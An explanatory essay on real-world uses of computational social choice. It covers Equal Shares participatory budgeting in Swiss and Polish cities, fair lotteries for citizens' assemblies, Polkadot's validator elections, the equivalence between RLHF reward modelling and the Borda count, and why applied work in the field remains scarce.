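*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a variant used by the committee in Winterthur. Members had virtual money both as individuals and as members of groups that assessed what the proposals contributed in particular fields. This lets people express both their own tastes and their judgement of what the city needs in the same calculation.

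*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) also lists the Dutch city of Assen among the method's users. The Polish county of Pruszków adopted the method, and the city of the same name then decided to use it for its whole civic budget, about 2.2 million złoty. In April 2025 the University of Warsaw called this the first such decision in Poland, although Świecie seems to have made the same one in 2023. Powiat Pruszkowski's *Opis sposobu wyboru projektów do realizacji w ramach Budżetu Inicjatyw Społecznych*, an annex to the county's rules, describes the method round by round.

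Few places use Equal Shares, and most of them are small. About 320 Polish municipalities had a civic budget at the end of 2022, and the University of Warsaw named only three that had chosen Equal Shares by April 2025. Warsaw, where the method's designers work, is not among them. Pabulib records versions of the vote-count rule for the city's elections from 2021 to 2024.

### A district where it would have failed

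Equal Shares can also leave most voters without a project. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) describes Helenka, a district of the Polish city of Zabrze, where the method would have left 97 per cent of voters without one. To see how this can happen, suppose ten voters share a budget of 100, so each controls 10. Nine of them support a swimming pool that costs 100, and the tenth wants a bench that costs 10. The nine have only 90 between them and cannot afford the pool, so the method buys the bench. The completion step does not help, since the pool no longer fits into the remaining 90. Choosing the project with the most votes would have funded the pool.

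The method treats each group's share as a strict limit. This protects minorities from a majority that would spend everything, but it can also block a majority that needs slightly more than its share. The paper's remedy, as its title suggests, is to allow limited overspending. A city could also compare the two results before adopting either, which is easy once the ballots are in a computer. An algorithm can't settle whether the city should then choose the result that more voters prefer, because that is a question about fairness.

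### Citizens' assemblies and a blockchain

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who study a public question and make recommendations. The volunteers usually don't resemble the population, so organisers set quotas for features such as age and sex. The quotas limit which panels are allowed but don't determine how to choose among them.

Suppose a panel has two seats, which must go to a man and a woman, one under forty and the other older. The volunteers are one younger woman, four older men, three older women and three younger men. There are thirteen allowed pairs. If the organisers pick one of these at random, each older man has a chance of 1 in 13, because he can serve only with the younger woman. They could instead choose the younger woman and a random older man four times out of seven, and a random older woman and younger man the other three times:

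| Volunteers | Chance if every pair is equally likely | Chance under the adjusted lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Younger woman | 31% | 57% |
| Each older man | 8% | 14% |
| Each older woman | 23% | 14% |
| Each younger man | 23% | 14% |

Everyone now has at least a one-in-seven chance, and no lottery over these pairs can give the least likely volunteer a better chance. The quotas make the younger woman's large advantage unavoidable. In 2021, Bailey Flanigan, Ariel Procaccia and three colleagues published algorithms in *Nature* for finding such lotteries. Organisers have used the method through the website Panelot to select several assemblies.

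Polkadot, a blockchain, uses a committee election to keep its records secure. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Holders of Polkadot's currency vote for validators, the operators who check new entries, and their votes are weighted by stake. If ten seats went to the candidates with the most votes, a bloc with 40 per cent of the stake could win them all by backing the same ten candidates while everyone else spread their votes widely. The bloc could then disrupt the ledger.

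Theorists had mostly worried that a committee might give a group too few seats, but in Polkadot the main concern was giving a group too many. The result also had to be quick to check, because the computers that maintain the ledger do not trust one another and cannot all repeat a long calculation. Polkadot's designers started from earlier work on proportional committees, and their requirements led to new work. In 2021, for example, Alfonso Cevallos and Alistair Stewart published a rule whose results others can verify to be secure and proportional.

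### A Borda count in AI training

People sometimes adopt a voting rule without noticing, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A program learns to score answers to fit these choices, and the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring answers. If the people disagree, the score combines their preferences, so it acts as a voting rule.

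In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that the standard method of scoring answers from people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count. If every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, an answer scores higher the more comparisons it wins on average. Borda's rule similarly scores a candidate by how often voters rank it above the others.

The method therefore has the weaknesses of Borda's rule, including its sensitivity to near-duplicates, which social choice theorists call clones. Suppose three of five people prefer answer *x* to answer *y*. Under Borda's rule, *x* wins by 3 points to 2. Someone then adds *z*, a slightly worse copy of *y*. The three people rank *x*, *y*, *z* and the other two rank *y*, *z*, *x*. All five rank *y* above *z*, so *y* gains 5 points, while *x* gains only 3. Now *y* wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed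 their mind about *x* and *y*.

Chatbots can easily produce many versions of the same answer, so the problem is plausible, but the equivalence with Borda's rule does not show how often the problem alters a trained system's behaviour. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer, William Zwicker and ten colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide how developers handle disagreement among the people who give feedback. So far this is advice to developers rather than a deployment of the field's methods.

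### Why such work remains rare

In the paper that grew out of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Baumeister and nine colleagues address this shortage of applications. They want more projects that begin with somebody's actual problem and continue through design and testing to use. They do not count computational experiments or general-purpose software alone as applied work, so by their standard Pabulib supports applied work but is not an example of it. This strict definition makes applied work look rarer than a looser one would, and they do not count papers, but the short list of cities above is consistent with their judgement that applications are scarce.

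Collective choice theory had practical applications before computer scientists took it up. In 1976, James Dyer and Ralph Miles published an article about using it to select trajectories for NASA's Mariner Jupiter/Saturn mission, later renamed Voyager. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick published on elections thirteen years later. More recent applications include scheduling conferences and allocating classrooms and bundles of donated food.

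Part of their explanation is that there is little demand. A group choosing a restaurant or a leader can invent a method on the spot, so it seldom occurs to anyone to ask a scientist. Such methods can be poor. The US National Science Foundation's revised procedure for allocating telescope time, for example, was open to manipulation. People who run an existing procedure may also be content with its results, and officials may suspect that theorists don't understand practical constraints. The case for a new method is easier to make when there is an obvious grievance. Some cities turned to Equal Shares after well-organised groups had captured a large part of the budget.

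The rest of the explanation concerns researchers, many of whom prefer a clean mathematical question to a client's ambiguous requirements. Reviewers know how to judge a theorem but not an account of why a city's software had to be redesigned, and applied papers tend to attract fewer citations. A program good enough for a paper also needs much more work before thousands of residents can use it, and somebody has to maintain it after the researchers leave. One city solved this by hiring a software company to build Equal Shares into its own voting system.

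Baumeister and colleagues' main practical advice, drawn from Wieliczka, is to start with a small problem close to home, where people already know and trust the researchers. Other cities became more willing once there was a working example. They also suggest applying for grants jointly with the partner and setting up a regular competition in which practitioners judge solutions to a real problem. They propose that the criteria for papers reward a faithful model over an elegant one, and that papers include records of mistakes, negotiations and changes of plan. They note that the conferences AAAI and IJCAI already have tracks for deployed systems and social impact, which researchers in the field have seldom used.

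Changing how reviewers work would remove one obstacle that the field controls, but it would not persuade a city council. Starting with small trials also has a drawback, because a council with a budget fifty times larger can reasonably doubt that results from a town of 30,000 people apply to it. The Aarau report may be a better model than most academic papers for the records Baumeister and colleagues ask for, since it includes missed targets and staff time as well as successes. For future projects, they suggest timetables for university classes and work shifts, office reassignments during building renovations, and fair public transport.
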